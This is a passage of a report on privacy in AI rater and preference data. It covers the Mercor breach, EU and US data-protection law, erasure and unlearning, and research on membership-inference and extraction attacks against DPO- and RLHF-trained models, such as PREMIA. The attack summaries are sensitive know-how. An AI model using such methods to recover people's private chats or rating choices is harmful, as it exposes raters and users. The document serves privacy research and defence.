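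Meta later ended all work with Mercor after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This seems to conflict with Mercor's statement in its June update that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with the company over the previous few months. Perhaps Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab. If the other labs did give it more work, Mercor lost one large customer because of the breach but little of its other business.

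A Hawaii resident filed the first reported class action on 1 April, before the extent of the loss was known. The suit alleges that Mercor did not encrypt sensitive data, limit access to it, monitor its systems for unusual activity or change its passwords regularly, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. Teiss reports that other suits accuse Mercor of monitoring contractors' activity, sharing their data with clients, and training AI systems on interview recordings without adequate disclosure. Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it complies with the law.

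These wider claims matter because better security would not address them. If Mercor did train a model on the interviews, it used workers' faces or voices for a second purpose they might not have expected, and it had a commercial reason to keep the recordings after deciding whether to hire them.

### Why the loss is hard to repair

Mercor could replace its stolen passwords and keys, and it says it now changes them regularly, but its experts cannot replace their faces. They can get new passports, with some trouble, but the names and dates of birth will be the same. Mercor offered them 24 months of credit monitoring, which may alert them when a thief tries to borrow in their names. Monitoring does little about a thief who impersonates them using their recorded faces and voices, and those recordings will still be usable after it ends.

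Stolen identity data could also help people commit the fraud that identity checks are meant to stop. The man who approached Bartolome could disguise his location, but he still needed a phone number and photo ID from someone in Spain. Documents and face videos from thousands of real experts might supply much of what he lacked. There is no evidence that anyone has used Mercor's data this way, and Mercor says it has found no fraudulent use of any kind. But if an annotation company keeps every document it checks, those documents could, once stolen, help people get past its own checks and its competitors'.

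The breach also shows that a laboratory's own security can do little to protect raters whose passports are kept on a supplier's system. Because several laboratories used Mercor, one intrusion could expose people who had worked for any of them.

### What would have limited the loss

The surest way to protect workers' data is to hold less of it. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 new workers a month. If it keeps their documents and videos for five years, a thief could take those of 600,000 people. If it deletes them after 30 days and records only that each person passed, the thief could take those of about 10,000. The platform would still need some records, such as tax details, and it could not compare a later face check with a deleted video. It could instead ask the worker to show the document again, which is inconvenient for her but much safer than keeping a permanent archive.

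A company can also store raters' identities apart from their work. Each rater's choices would be labeled with a random number, and the list matching numbers to names would be kept in another system with its own keys. A thief who broke into only one of the systems could not link raters to their choices. Mercor's experience suggests that separation helps. Mercor says the effect on customers' information was very limited because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. That arrangement protected the customers, but not the identity documents that Mercor kept.

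Restricting what each key can open would limit how far an intruder can get with a stolen one. LiteLLM passes requests between applications and AI services, so a machine that runs it needs keys to those services but has no obvious need to open an archive of interviews. Mercor has not explained how the intruder got from LiteLLM to the personal data. If the stolen keys also opened the archive, narrower keys would have contained the attack. Keys that expire within hours would also help, but less so if the malicious software is still running and can steal their replacements.

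Companies can also wait before installing software updates. The altered versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes, so a company that waited a week before accepting any routine update would not have installed them. Waiting delays genuine improvements, and urgent security fixes would need an exception. Checking each supplier's reputation would have helped less, since LiteLLM was popular and respected, and the attackers had reached it through a security tool.

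The improvements Mercor lists since the breach include audits of outside software, regular credential changes, tighter network controls, independent penetration tests, and round-the-clock monitoring. These measures make another theft less likely, but they don't reduce the amount of personal data a successful thief would find.

Laboratories could press for that, because they choose their suppliers and, as Meta has shown, can leave them. A contract could limit how long a supplier keeps raters' documents and recordings, require proof of deletion, and let the laboratory inspect the storage. Inspectors would need explicit instructions to check how the supplier protects raters' data, because a laboratory worried about its trade secrets might check only the protection of its own labelling guidelines.

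Spreading the work among more suppliers would make each theft smaller, but a rater who signed up with four platforms would have to give images of her face and passport to four companies. An independent verifier could instead check her once and tell each platform only that she had passed. This would leave fewer copies to steal, but the verifier would become the most attractive target unless it also deleted the images after checking them.

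## What does the law require of those who collect this data?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the strictest general rules. It covers any information about an identifiable person, and it applies to foreign companies when they offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The United States has no federal equivalent, so raters in Vienna and Chicago who do the same work for the same platform have quite different rights.

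A user's message is personal data if anyone can trace it to her. A rater's labels are very probably her personal data too, for as long as someone can connect them to her, because picking answer A expresses an opinion on it. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are information about the examiner as well as the candidate, and in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that an opinion is necessarily linked to the person who holds it.

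### Who answers for the data

The GDPR gives most duties to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a laboratory sends users' conversations to an annotation company for ranking, the laboratory is normally the controller and the company is its processor. Their contract must limit the company to the laboratory's documented instructions, bind everyone who reads the data to confidentiality, and forbid subcontracting without permission.

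The roles usually change for data about the raters. The annotation company is the controller because it decides whom to recruit, which documents to demand and which trackers to run. If the laboratory helps decide these things, for instance by insisting on weekly face checks, the two may be joint controllers. A processor that uses data for its own purposes, such as training its own model on a client's conversations, becomes a controller for that use.

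Showing European users' chats to a rater outside the EU generally counts as a transfer, which needs a legal safeguard such as contract terms approved by the European Commission. But some raters work through rented accounts, so someone in Kenya using a Spaniard's account could read those chats without the laboratory knowing that a transfer had taken place.

### Consent, contract or legitimate interest

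A controller needs a legal ground for each use of personal data. The GDPR lists six, and the three that matter most here are the person's consent, necessity for a contract with that person, and the controller's legitimate interest.

In Europe, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Silence doesn't count, so a developer that trains on conversations unless users opt out cannot call this consent and has to rely on another legal ground. Consent is not free if refusing it puts the person at a disadvantage, or if a company makes a contract depend on consent to processing that the contract doesn't need. A rater who must accept keystroke tracking to get any work has therefore probably not given valid consent, even if she ticked a box agreeing to it. Scale, which says that Outlier's contributors must consent, might do better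 to argue that particular checks are necessary to pay the right person or prevent fraud. It would then have to justify each check separately.

Developers most often rely on legitimate interest as their legal ground for training. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained how to assess it in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The developer must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, and building a conversational assistant can qualify. The developer must also show that it needs the data and has no less intrusive way to reach the same goal. The interests and rights of the people whose data it uses must not outweigh its own interest.

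The last step depends partly on what people can reasonably expect, given what the company told them and the setting in which they wrote. Some evidence from Project Lily suggests that users believe no person reads their conversations, which would weigh against human review of chats. A developer can shift the balance back in its favour with measures beyond those the law already requires. The EDPB's examples include an unconditional opt-out before training starts and the replacement of real names with invented ones.

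In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, accepting that the company had a legitimate interest in doing so. Legitimate interest is harder to argue for private chats, because people don't expect strangers to read them as they do with public posts.

Two principles apply whatever legal ground a company relies on. Under purpose limitation, a company that collected data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one, so a recording made to decide whether to hire someone isn't automatically available for training a model. Under data minimisation, the company may use only the data its purpose requires, so OpenAI could more easily justify showing a user's memory summary to reviewers judging how ChatGPT used it than to reviewers checking a lasagne recipe.

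### Health, politics and faces

The GDPR prohibits the use of some kinds of data unless a special exception applies. These include data about health, political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin, and sexual orientation, as well as biometric data used to identify someone. The most relevant exception is explicit consent, and legitimate interest does not qualify as one.

The invented woman's message about sertraline and pregnancy is health data, and any large collection of chats will contain thousands like it. The EDPB cites a 2023 Court of Justice ruling against Meta, which held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when collecting them, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies. On a strict reading, a developer therefore needs an exception for its entire store of conversations.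 Filtering out messages about health before storing them for training would help, but it would also remove the examples from which a model learns to answer medical questions safely. Asking users for explicit consent would keep those examples, but the sample would be smaller and less representative.

Labels can fall under the same prohibition. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that data which indirectly reveals a sensitive fact counts as sensitive. A long series of political choices recorded under one ID number could qualify, though it is unclear how reliable the inference must be before the stricter rules apply. A company that asks raters directly for their religion or ethnicity, as PRISM did, clearly needs an exception from the start.

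A photograph of a face becomes biometric data once software measures it to identify the person. Repeated face checks on raters therefore usually need explicit consent, which must be freely given. A platform could give raters a real choice by offering an alternative, such as a short video call in which an employee compares the rater's face with her passport photo.

### Duties while the company holds the data

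A company must assess the risks to people before it starts any processing likely to put them at high risk. Large-scale use of sensitive data is one of the law's examples, so a programme that shows health conversations to hundreds of contractors would almost certainly need an assessment. If the company finds a high risk it cannot reduce, it must consult the regulator before going ahead.

The GDPR requires security that matches the risk, and mentions encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes and keeping the key separately). After a breach, the controller must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It may send an incomplete report and add details later. A processor must alert the controller without undue delay. The controller must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A European company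 in Mercor's position could not have waited until its investigation ended to report the breach.

Anyone can ask a controller for a copy of their data and an account of its use, and the controller normally has a month to reply. This right helps raters, who often can't see how a platform scores them. Part of the case against Scale is based on it. Uber drivers have also used the right to defend their working conditions (Turki, 2026, *Digitaler Omnibus*, netzpolitik.org).

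Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the law's basic principles or denying people their rights. The limits are half as high for failures such as poor security or late breach notices. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €800 million for training without a legal ground. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €20 million, a fifth of its turnover.

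### When a finished model contains personal data

All these duties clearly apply to the stored records. Whether they also apply to a model trained on the records depends on whether the model holds personal data, and European regulators once disagreed about that. In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued that a large language model stores no personal data, since its parameters are only statistical patterns in text. In December 2024 the EDPB rejected that as a general rule. It reasoned that information from the training data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and that people have extracted such information from some models.

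Under the EDPB's test, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from it is insignificant. The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant. Both conditions must hold for every person in the data. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, along with their cost, the time they take and the technology available.

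The same model can therefore pass or fail depending on who has access to it. A reward model that stays on a laboratory's servers faces fewer attackers than a language model whose parameters anyone can download. The developer has to support its claim with documents and tests, and passing a test against known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. If the documents don't show that the developer's measures worked, the regulator can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The next section covers how well such attacks work on preference data.

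Models built to store facts about particular people can't count as anonymous. The EDPB's example is a model tuned to imitate one person's voice. The model in the PRISM follow-up that learned a set of numbers for each participant looks similar, because those numbers are meant to record that person's preferences.

If a developer trained a model without a valid legal ground, regulators can fine the developer, suspend the processing, or order the erasure of the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided that is proportionate. They may consider how serious the breach was, how many people's data it involved, and whether retraining would remedy it.

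The effect on later use depends on whether the model is anonymous:

- If the model still holds personal data and the same company runs it, the unlawful training counts against the company when a regulator judges the later use. An order to delete the data also stops the company from using it further.
- If another company runs such a model, it must have made reasonable checks on where the data came from. A buyer could not easily excuse itself for using a model trained on data stolen from Mercor if the theft was public knowledge.
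- If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use.

The last rule gives developers a good reason to invest in privacy protection, but it could also reward a company that trains unlawfully and cleans up afterwards. Regulators can still punish the original training. The opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts, which may interpret the law differently.

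### The changes now before the EU

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package with two tracks, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*. One track amended the AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI systems, mainly by postponing deadlines. Governments gave the amendments final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and they have been in force since July. They did not change the GDPR duties described above.

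The other track would change these rules but is not yet law. The Commission wanted to let companies rely on legitimate interest to train and run AI systems. The member states opposed this in an April 2026 draft, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On 21 October, however, they adopted a negotiating position that includes it. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate a final text with the member states.

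Commentators disagree about how much the AI clause would change. In *AI*, noyb's response to the vote, founder Max Schrems called the clause "digital expropriation" and argued that companies' profits would typically override people's rights. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads it more narrowly. The clause refers to the existing rule on legitimate interest, which already requires a company to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, and it keeps their right to object. This narrower reading fits the structure of the law better. But companies would surely argue that legislators meant the new clause to change something, and courts might then give less weight to users' interests than they do now.

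The member states' text would also allow sensitive data to remain in a training set if it got there incidentally, but a company that found such data would have to delete it. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This exception might cover a stray mention of pregnancy in a request for recipes. It fits less well when a project selects medical conversations for review, since the developer would be collecting the health data on purpose.

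The text would also confirm that coded data isn't personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind the codes, as the Court of Justice accepted in *EDPS v SRB*. A laboratory that receives only random rater numbers, while the annotation company keeps the names, might then have no data protection duties to the raters for holding their labels. Processors couldn't use this exemption. It would also apply only if the laboratory couldn't identify anyone, which is doubtful when it receives each rater's age, country, religion and job along with the number.

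Finally, companies would have 96 hours to report a breach instead of 72, and would have to report only breaches likely to put people at high risk. They might then never report many smaller leaks of raters' data to a regulator.

Some compliance professionals dislike the reform, even though it should simplify their work. In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*). They don't represent AI developers, and their clients have more to lose from a privacy scandal than from slower models.

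### What platform workers gain

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives further rights to people who work through apps. It applies to work done entirely online as well as to food couriers and drivers, and it appears to cover platforms that use software to assign rating tasks, as Outlier does.

The directive presumes that a worker is an employee where the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, and the platform has to prove otherwise (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, 2026). A time limit on every task and an automated system that rations work would support a rater's claim to employee status, while freedom to choose her hours would count against it.

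The rules on software also apply to self-employed raters. Platforms must tell raters about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them, and must let raters contest important decisions and have a person review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Only a person may decide to suspend or close an account. This would help honest raters whom a fraud detector flags by mistake.

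Article 7 of the directive goes further than the GDPR by banning some uses of data even with the worker's consent. A platform may not use automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, to collect data while they are not working or offering to work, or to infer their political opinions, religion or health. It may not identify a worker by searching a database of many people's faces, but it may still compare her face with her own document. The directive therefore limits Outlier's repeated face checks less than it limits some possible uses of its other tracking.

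The ban on inferring opinions could conflict with how laboratories collect this data. A laboratory that wants a politically balanced panel might estimate raters' politics from their earlier labels. On a natural reading, the ban would prevent the platform from doing this with automated monitoring. The laboratory might still be able to ask raters to state their views voluntarily, subject to the GDPR's rules on sensitive data.

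Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four missed it. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted laws. The fourth appears to be Lithuania. noyb filed its complaints against Scale in four countries, and only Italy is among those that met the deadline. Raters in countries without such a law must wait for one, because a worker generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company.

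### The United States

American law starts from what a company promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A company that says little about privacy therefore risks less than one that breaks its promises, though an omission can be deceptive if it leaves people with a false impression.

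The closest precedent for human review of chats is the FTC's 2023 case against Ring, which sells home security cameras. The agency alleged that Ring let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and used the videos to train algorithms without proper consent. In the agency's view, a general mention of product improvement in the terms was not enough for consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete the models it had derived from unlawfully reviewed videos. In 2021, the photo app Everalbum had to delete face recognition models it had built from users' photos.

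These were settlements, so no court ruled on whether the FTC may order a company to delete a model without its consent. The models were also narrow and fairly cheap to replace. Deleting a leading chatbot would cost its developer far more, giving it strong reason to contest the order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, though it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order.

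In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on privacy policies, safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. A subpoena does not mean that either company broke the law. If the agency looks at human review, it could compare what the companies told users with what contractors saw, as it did with Ring.

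California's privacy law is closer to the GDPR. It lets people see, correct and delete personal information that a large business has collected from them, and limit its use of sensitive information. Unlike most other states' privacy laws, it covers employees, job applicants and contractors, so Californian raters can use it. Since 2025 the law has stated that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. After certain breaches caused by poor security, Californians can also claim roughly $100 to $800 each without proving a loss. A theft of 5,000 Californians' data could therefore cost the company $0.5 million to $4 million.

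Under Illinois's biometrics law, before a company scans someone's face or records a voiceprint, it must tell them in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must destroy the data once the purpose is fulfilled or within three years of its last contact with the person, whichever comes first. People can sue without showing harm and recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless one. Since 2024, each person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same method. A platform that negligently failed to get releases from 1,000 raters would owe them up to $1 million.

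The Illinois law gives raters notice, a deadline for destroying their data and an easy way to sue. But it expressly allows an employer to make the release a condition of employment, so raters have no right under it to work without the scan. Consent obtained this way would be suspect under the GDPR.

### A rater asks for erasure

Suppose a rater in Vienna spent a year comparing answers for an annotation company. A laboratory used her 2,000 choices to train a reward model, then used the reward model to train a chatbot. She now leaves the platform and asks both the company and the laboratory to erase her data.

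Her right depends on the legal basis the companies used. If they relied on consent, she can withdraw it, though this doesn't make the earlier training unlawful. If they relied on legitimate interest, she can object on grounds relating to her situation, and the companies must stop unless they can show compelling reasons to continue. She can also demand erasure if they no longer need the data or should never have processed it. If one of these grounds applies, the companies have a month to act, or up to three in complicated cases.

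| What the companies hold | Must they erase it? |
|---|---|
| Her ID documents and face videos | Yes, unless a specific law requires them to keep copies |
| Recordings of her screen, keystrokes and mouse | Yes, apart from anything needed for a legal dispute |
| Payment and tax records | Not while the law requires the company to keep them |
| Her 2,000 labels | Yes, or make them anonymous |
| The prompts and the models' answers | Not at her request, unless they contain information about her |
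| The reward model and the chatbot | Disputed |

The Austrian regulator accepted in 2018 that a company can satisfy an erasure request by anonymizing the data. The laboratory could try this by removing her rater number from every label and mixing her records with other raters' records. Deleting only her name wouldn't be enough, because 2,000 choices under one number could still reveal who she is. The annotation company must also pass her request on to anyone who received her data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

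The dispute about the models depends on whether anyone could realistically recover her choices from them. If nobody could, the models are anonymous, so the GDPR doesn't apply to them and the laboratory can keep both. If someone could, she has a strong argument that her right extends to them. Regulators would probably still hesitate to order a chatbot destroyed over one person's lawfully collected labels, given the cost and the small number of records. They would have better reason to order it if the laboratory had unlawfully used the labels of thousands of raters.

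Removing her influence is technically possible. The laboratory can delete her records and retrain from the version of the model that existed before it used them, without repeating the pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues reported that alignment training for the largest InstructGPT model took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. Developers now use a much larger share of their computing for the later stages, so the saving would be smaller today. The laboratory would also have to retrain every model that depended on her labels, starting with the reward model, then the chatbot, then any other model trained on the chatbot's answers.

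A developer can plan for such requests. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a model on each, and combining their predictions. If a laboratory split its reward model's training data into 20 parts and kept all of a rater's choices in one of them, it would need to retrain only one of the 20 models when she left. However, each model would learn from less data and might predict people's preferences less well. The laboratory would also still need to deal with the chatbot trained with the old reward model, since retraining the reward model would not change it.

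Some methods use less computation by adjusting the finished model so that it behaves as though it had never seen certain records, but they are hard to trust. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested several on text that models were supposed to forget. Where the methods also tried to preserve the model's general ability, the models still retained 21% of that knowledge on average. After the researchers stored the parameters less precisely, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. These experiments used passages of text. One rater's choices may affect a model much less, which would make their influence easier to erase but also harder to check for. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that training with and without a given record can lead to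 the same parameters. An inspector therefore can't prove from the model alone that a developer removed someone's influence, and has to examine how it was trained.

A workable compromise would be to erase the rater's records at once, leave her out of the next training run, and retire the old model on a fixed date. This would probably satisfy her if the model reveals nothing about her, but the GDPR doesn't explicitly allow a company to wait for its next release. The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object while erasure is still simple. The laboratory also needs a log of which records went into which model to be able to tell the rater which models were trained on her data.

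## Can private feedback be recovered from a trained model?

The rater in Vienna has a strong claim over the chatbot itself only if someone could realistically recover her choices from it. Researchers test for such leaks with two main kinds of attack. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether the developer trained the model on it. In extraction, the attacker gets the model to reproduce training data exactly or almost exactly, without having the whole text beforehand.

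Extraction is the greater danger to users. If a chatbot wrote out the message about sertraline for a stranger, the stranger would learn about a pregnancy and a medication. Membership inference reveals less, because the attacker must already have the message. But *Leaky Students* (2026), which attacks models trained under the guidance of other models, points out that a record's inclusion in the training data can itself be sensitive. If a clinic tuned a chatbot only on its own patients' conversations, proof that the woman's message was among them would show that she was a patient there.

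The private part of a rater's feedback is usually the label, which records the answer she preferred. An attacker who knows the prompt and both answers can try to infer the label from the model, using much the same techniques as membership inference.

### How to read an attack's score

A membership attack scores each record, and records in the training data should score higher. Researchers usually summarise its success as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

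Even when an attack has a high AUROC, most of its hits can be wrong if few of the records tested were in the training data. If the attack's scores for training records and for other records follow bell curves of the same width, an attack with an AUROC of 0.93 can catch about 79% of training records while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. In a set of 1,000 records, half of them from the training data, it would flag 395 correctly and 50 wrongly. If only ten of the 1,000 were from the training data, it would flag about eight correctly and 99 wrongly.

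Someone who had opted out of training but suspected that the company had used her chats anyway could use the same attack to check. If she tested fifty chats, she would expect the attack to flag about five if the company had trained on none of them, and about forty if it had trained on them all.

### PREMIA and the gap between DPO and PPO

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, introduced PREMIA, an attack designed for preference records. It compares the aligned model with a reference model, ideally the version from just before preference training. For each answer, the attacker calculates $\rho(y)$, the same ratio of the two models' probabilities as in the DPO loss. Training on a record should raise this ratio for the chosen answer and lower it for the rejected one, so the score for the whole record is the difference:

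$$\Delta\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

In the invented case, training might multiply the probability of the useful answer about sertraline by 3 and that of the refusal by 0.4, for a score of 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. For a similar record that the model had never trained on, the ratios might be 1.3 and 0.9, for a score of only 0.4.

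Feng and colleagues tried this on two public datasets. One pairs answers to questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and counts the answer with more votes as the preferred one. The other pairs texts based on IMDB film reviews and prefers the more positive text. They trained several models on each dataset, once with DPO and once with PPO. These are the AUROCs for whole records:

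| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

On Stack Exchange, PREMIA detected most records after DPO but did little better than guessing after PPO. Comparing the chosen and rejected answers helped a great deal. For Mistral-7B, the attack scored 0.80 using only the chosen answer and 0.76 using only the rejected one, while older attacks that ignore the pairing scored between 0.54 and 0.63. The PPO version of Mistral-7B also earned a higher average reward than the DPO version, so PPO's privacy did not make the model worse.

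The larger models leaked almost nothing on IMDB, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the ease of the task. Mistral-7B picked the preferred text over 90% of the time after a fifth of its first pass through the data. Once a model has learned a simple rule such as "prefer the positive text", it predicts labels for new records as well as for those it trained on, so the training records no longer stand out. If this explanation is right, the labels most at risk are those a model cannot predict from other people's labels, such as an unusual opinion about religion, and raters would have the most reason to hide these.

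### Why DPO leaks more

DPO training widens the gap between the two ratios, which is almost exactly what PREMIA measures. Under PPO, the two answers in a record can influence the language model only through the reward model, which gives each newly generated answer a single number.

Feng and colleagues also make a theoretical argument. For an attacker who starts with even odds, the best estimate that a record $z$ was in the training data has the form

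$$\Pr(z \text{ was in the training data} \mid \theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\tau(z)-\ell(\theta,z)}{T}\right)\right],$$

where $\ell(\theta,z)$ is the model's loss on the record, $\tau(z)$ is roughly the loss to expect from a model that had not trained on it, $T$ reflects the randomness of training, and the average is over the rest of the training data. A loss far below $\tau(z)$ gives the record away. DPO pushes down the loss on the collected answers themselves, so it should leak at least as much as PPO. The proof assumes that both methods reach their exact optimum, drops the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and treats $\tau$ as the same for every record. It supports the direction of the gap but says nothing about its size.

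The experiments may exaggerate that size. The DPO models made three passes over the data at a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) about nine times that of the PPO models, and larger adjustments to the same records tend to leave clearer traces. But in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) still found a leak after much gentler training. They tuned a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model on Anthropic's public preference data, using a hundredth of the learning rate in Feng's DPO runs and stopping after 100 steps. An attack adapted from PREMIA reached an average AUROC of 0.80, though each of the three runs compared at most 100 training records with an equal number of other records.

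Yang and colleagues then tried a simple defence, adding synthetic records in which the chosen answer kept an invented identifier secret and the rejected one disclosed it. The overall AUROC fell to about 0.6, at least partly because the test now included synthetic records that were hard to detect. On the original records about helpfulness and harmlessness, the attack still scored 0.81 with the most synthetic records added.

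Another kind of synthetic data, generated under differential privacy, did better. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) applied PREMIA's approach to models tuned with OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. Detection was close to random guessing when the models trained on the synthetic records instead of the real ones.

### Can an attacker recover the label?

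Jiang and colleagues tested this more directly. Their attacker uses the model to guess which of two answers the rater chose. Many guesses will be right because most people prefer the better answer, so the raw success rate is a poor measure of privacy risk. They therefore measured how much preference training improved the guesses on training records, and subtracted the improvement on records left out of training. If success rose by 20 percentage points on the training records and by 10 on the others, the 10-point difference would suggest memorisation.

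This advantage was between 7 and 10 points on three public datasets after ordinary DPO, and below 1 point after training with methods that protect the labels. Even with a 10-point advantage, an attacker would often guess wrong about any one choice, but if an ID number linked a rater's records, the attacker could again combine many weak guesses.

DPO may not be the only source of the leak. Before DPO, developers often train the model on the chosen answers alone, and Jiang and colleagues note that this also exposes the labels. They avoid the problem by training equally on the chosen and rejected answers at that stage.

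### What the attacker needs

PREMIA requires the full text of the record, the probabilities that the aligned model assigns to particular answers, and a reference model. The reference model is the easiest to obtain, because many organisations tune open models whose earlier versions anyone can download. The attack also works with an imperfect substitute. When Feng and colleagues used a reference model from the same family but of a different size, the AUROC on Stack Exchange fell only to between 0.86 and 0.88.

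Commercial chatbots are better protected, because users generally see only the text of a reply and can't look up the probability the model assigns to an answer they supply. Feng and colleagues leave attacks on closed models to future work. This protection doesn't cover the company's own staff, and it disappears if someone steals the parameters.

Reward models have received less attention. PREMIA's results cover the language model trained with PPO, not the reward model used to train it. The reward model learns directly from the records, with a loss of the same form as DPO's, so it could well leak as much as a DPO-trained model to anyone who can query it. A laboratory that publishes its reward model, or shares it with a contractor, could lose the privacy advantage that RLHF otherwise seems to have.

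Alignment data is also more exposed than most pre-training data. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) explains that membership attacks on pre-training data are largely ineffective because a model is usually trained on each item only once, among an enormous variety of text. Some attacks appeared to work only because researchers had compared older training texts with newer texts from outside the training set, so the attacks were detecting the age of the texts, not membership. Preference datasets are far smaller, and developers may train on them several times.

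### From detecting a record to reproducing it

Detecting a record is easier than getting a model to write it out. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) studied the harder problem, extraction, in models that help programmers complete code. They generated about 6,500 pieces of Python code and planted file paths containing invented people's names in some of them. They counted an example as memorised if the model, given the surrounding code, completed it almost exactly and a comparison model that had never trained on it did not.

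| How the developer used the examples | Whole examples memorised | Planted file paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Trained the model on them directly | 17.6% | 50% |
| Trained only the reward model on the full examples, then used RLHF | 0.9% | 0% |
| Trained with a close relative of DPO | 18.2–19.5% | 0.6% |

As in PREMIA, the left-hand column shows that records leak much more when the language model trains on them than when they pass through a reward model. But the model trained with the relative of DPO almost never reproduced the planted names, so direct preference training evidently does not leak every kind of detail at the same rate. The comparison is imperfect because the last row comes from different models.

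Pappu and colleagues found that the model memorised fewer than 0.5% of the prompts used in RLHF's final stage, reinforcement learning, even after 70 passes. But RLHF usually begins with fine-tuning on example answers, and of the 319 examples memorised in that stage, between 43% and 47% remained memorised after reinforcement learning. A developer who fine-tunes on the woman's conversation therefore cannot count on the later stages to remove it.

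These tests look for nearly identical text, so they may miss a lot. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, examined OLMo 2, whose developers have published its training data and parameters. They used formatting introduced only after pre-training to make OLMo 2 generate a million texts. For each text, they then searched for the closest match among the 939,000 examples from the model's supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate sample answers.

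Barbero and colleagues compared texts by meaning rather than spelling, using a second model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. In one case, OLMo 2 reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the same problem, solution and right answer, but changed all four wrong options. The two versions scored 0.99 for similarity in meaning but only 0.70 for spelling, well below the usual threshold of 0.9. By a conservative estimate, matching by spelling would have missed at least nine-tenths of what they could extract.

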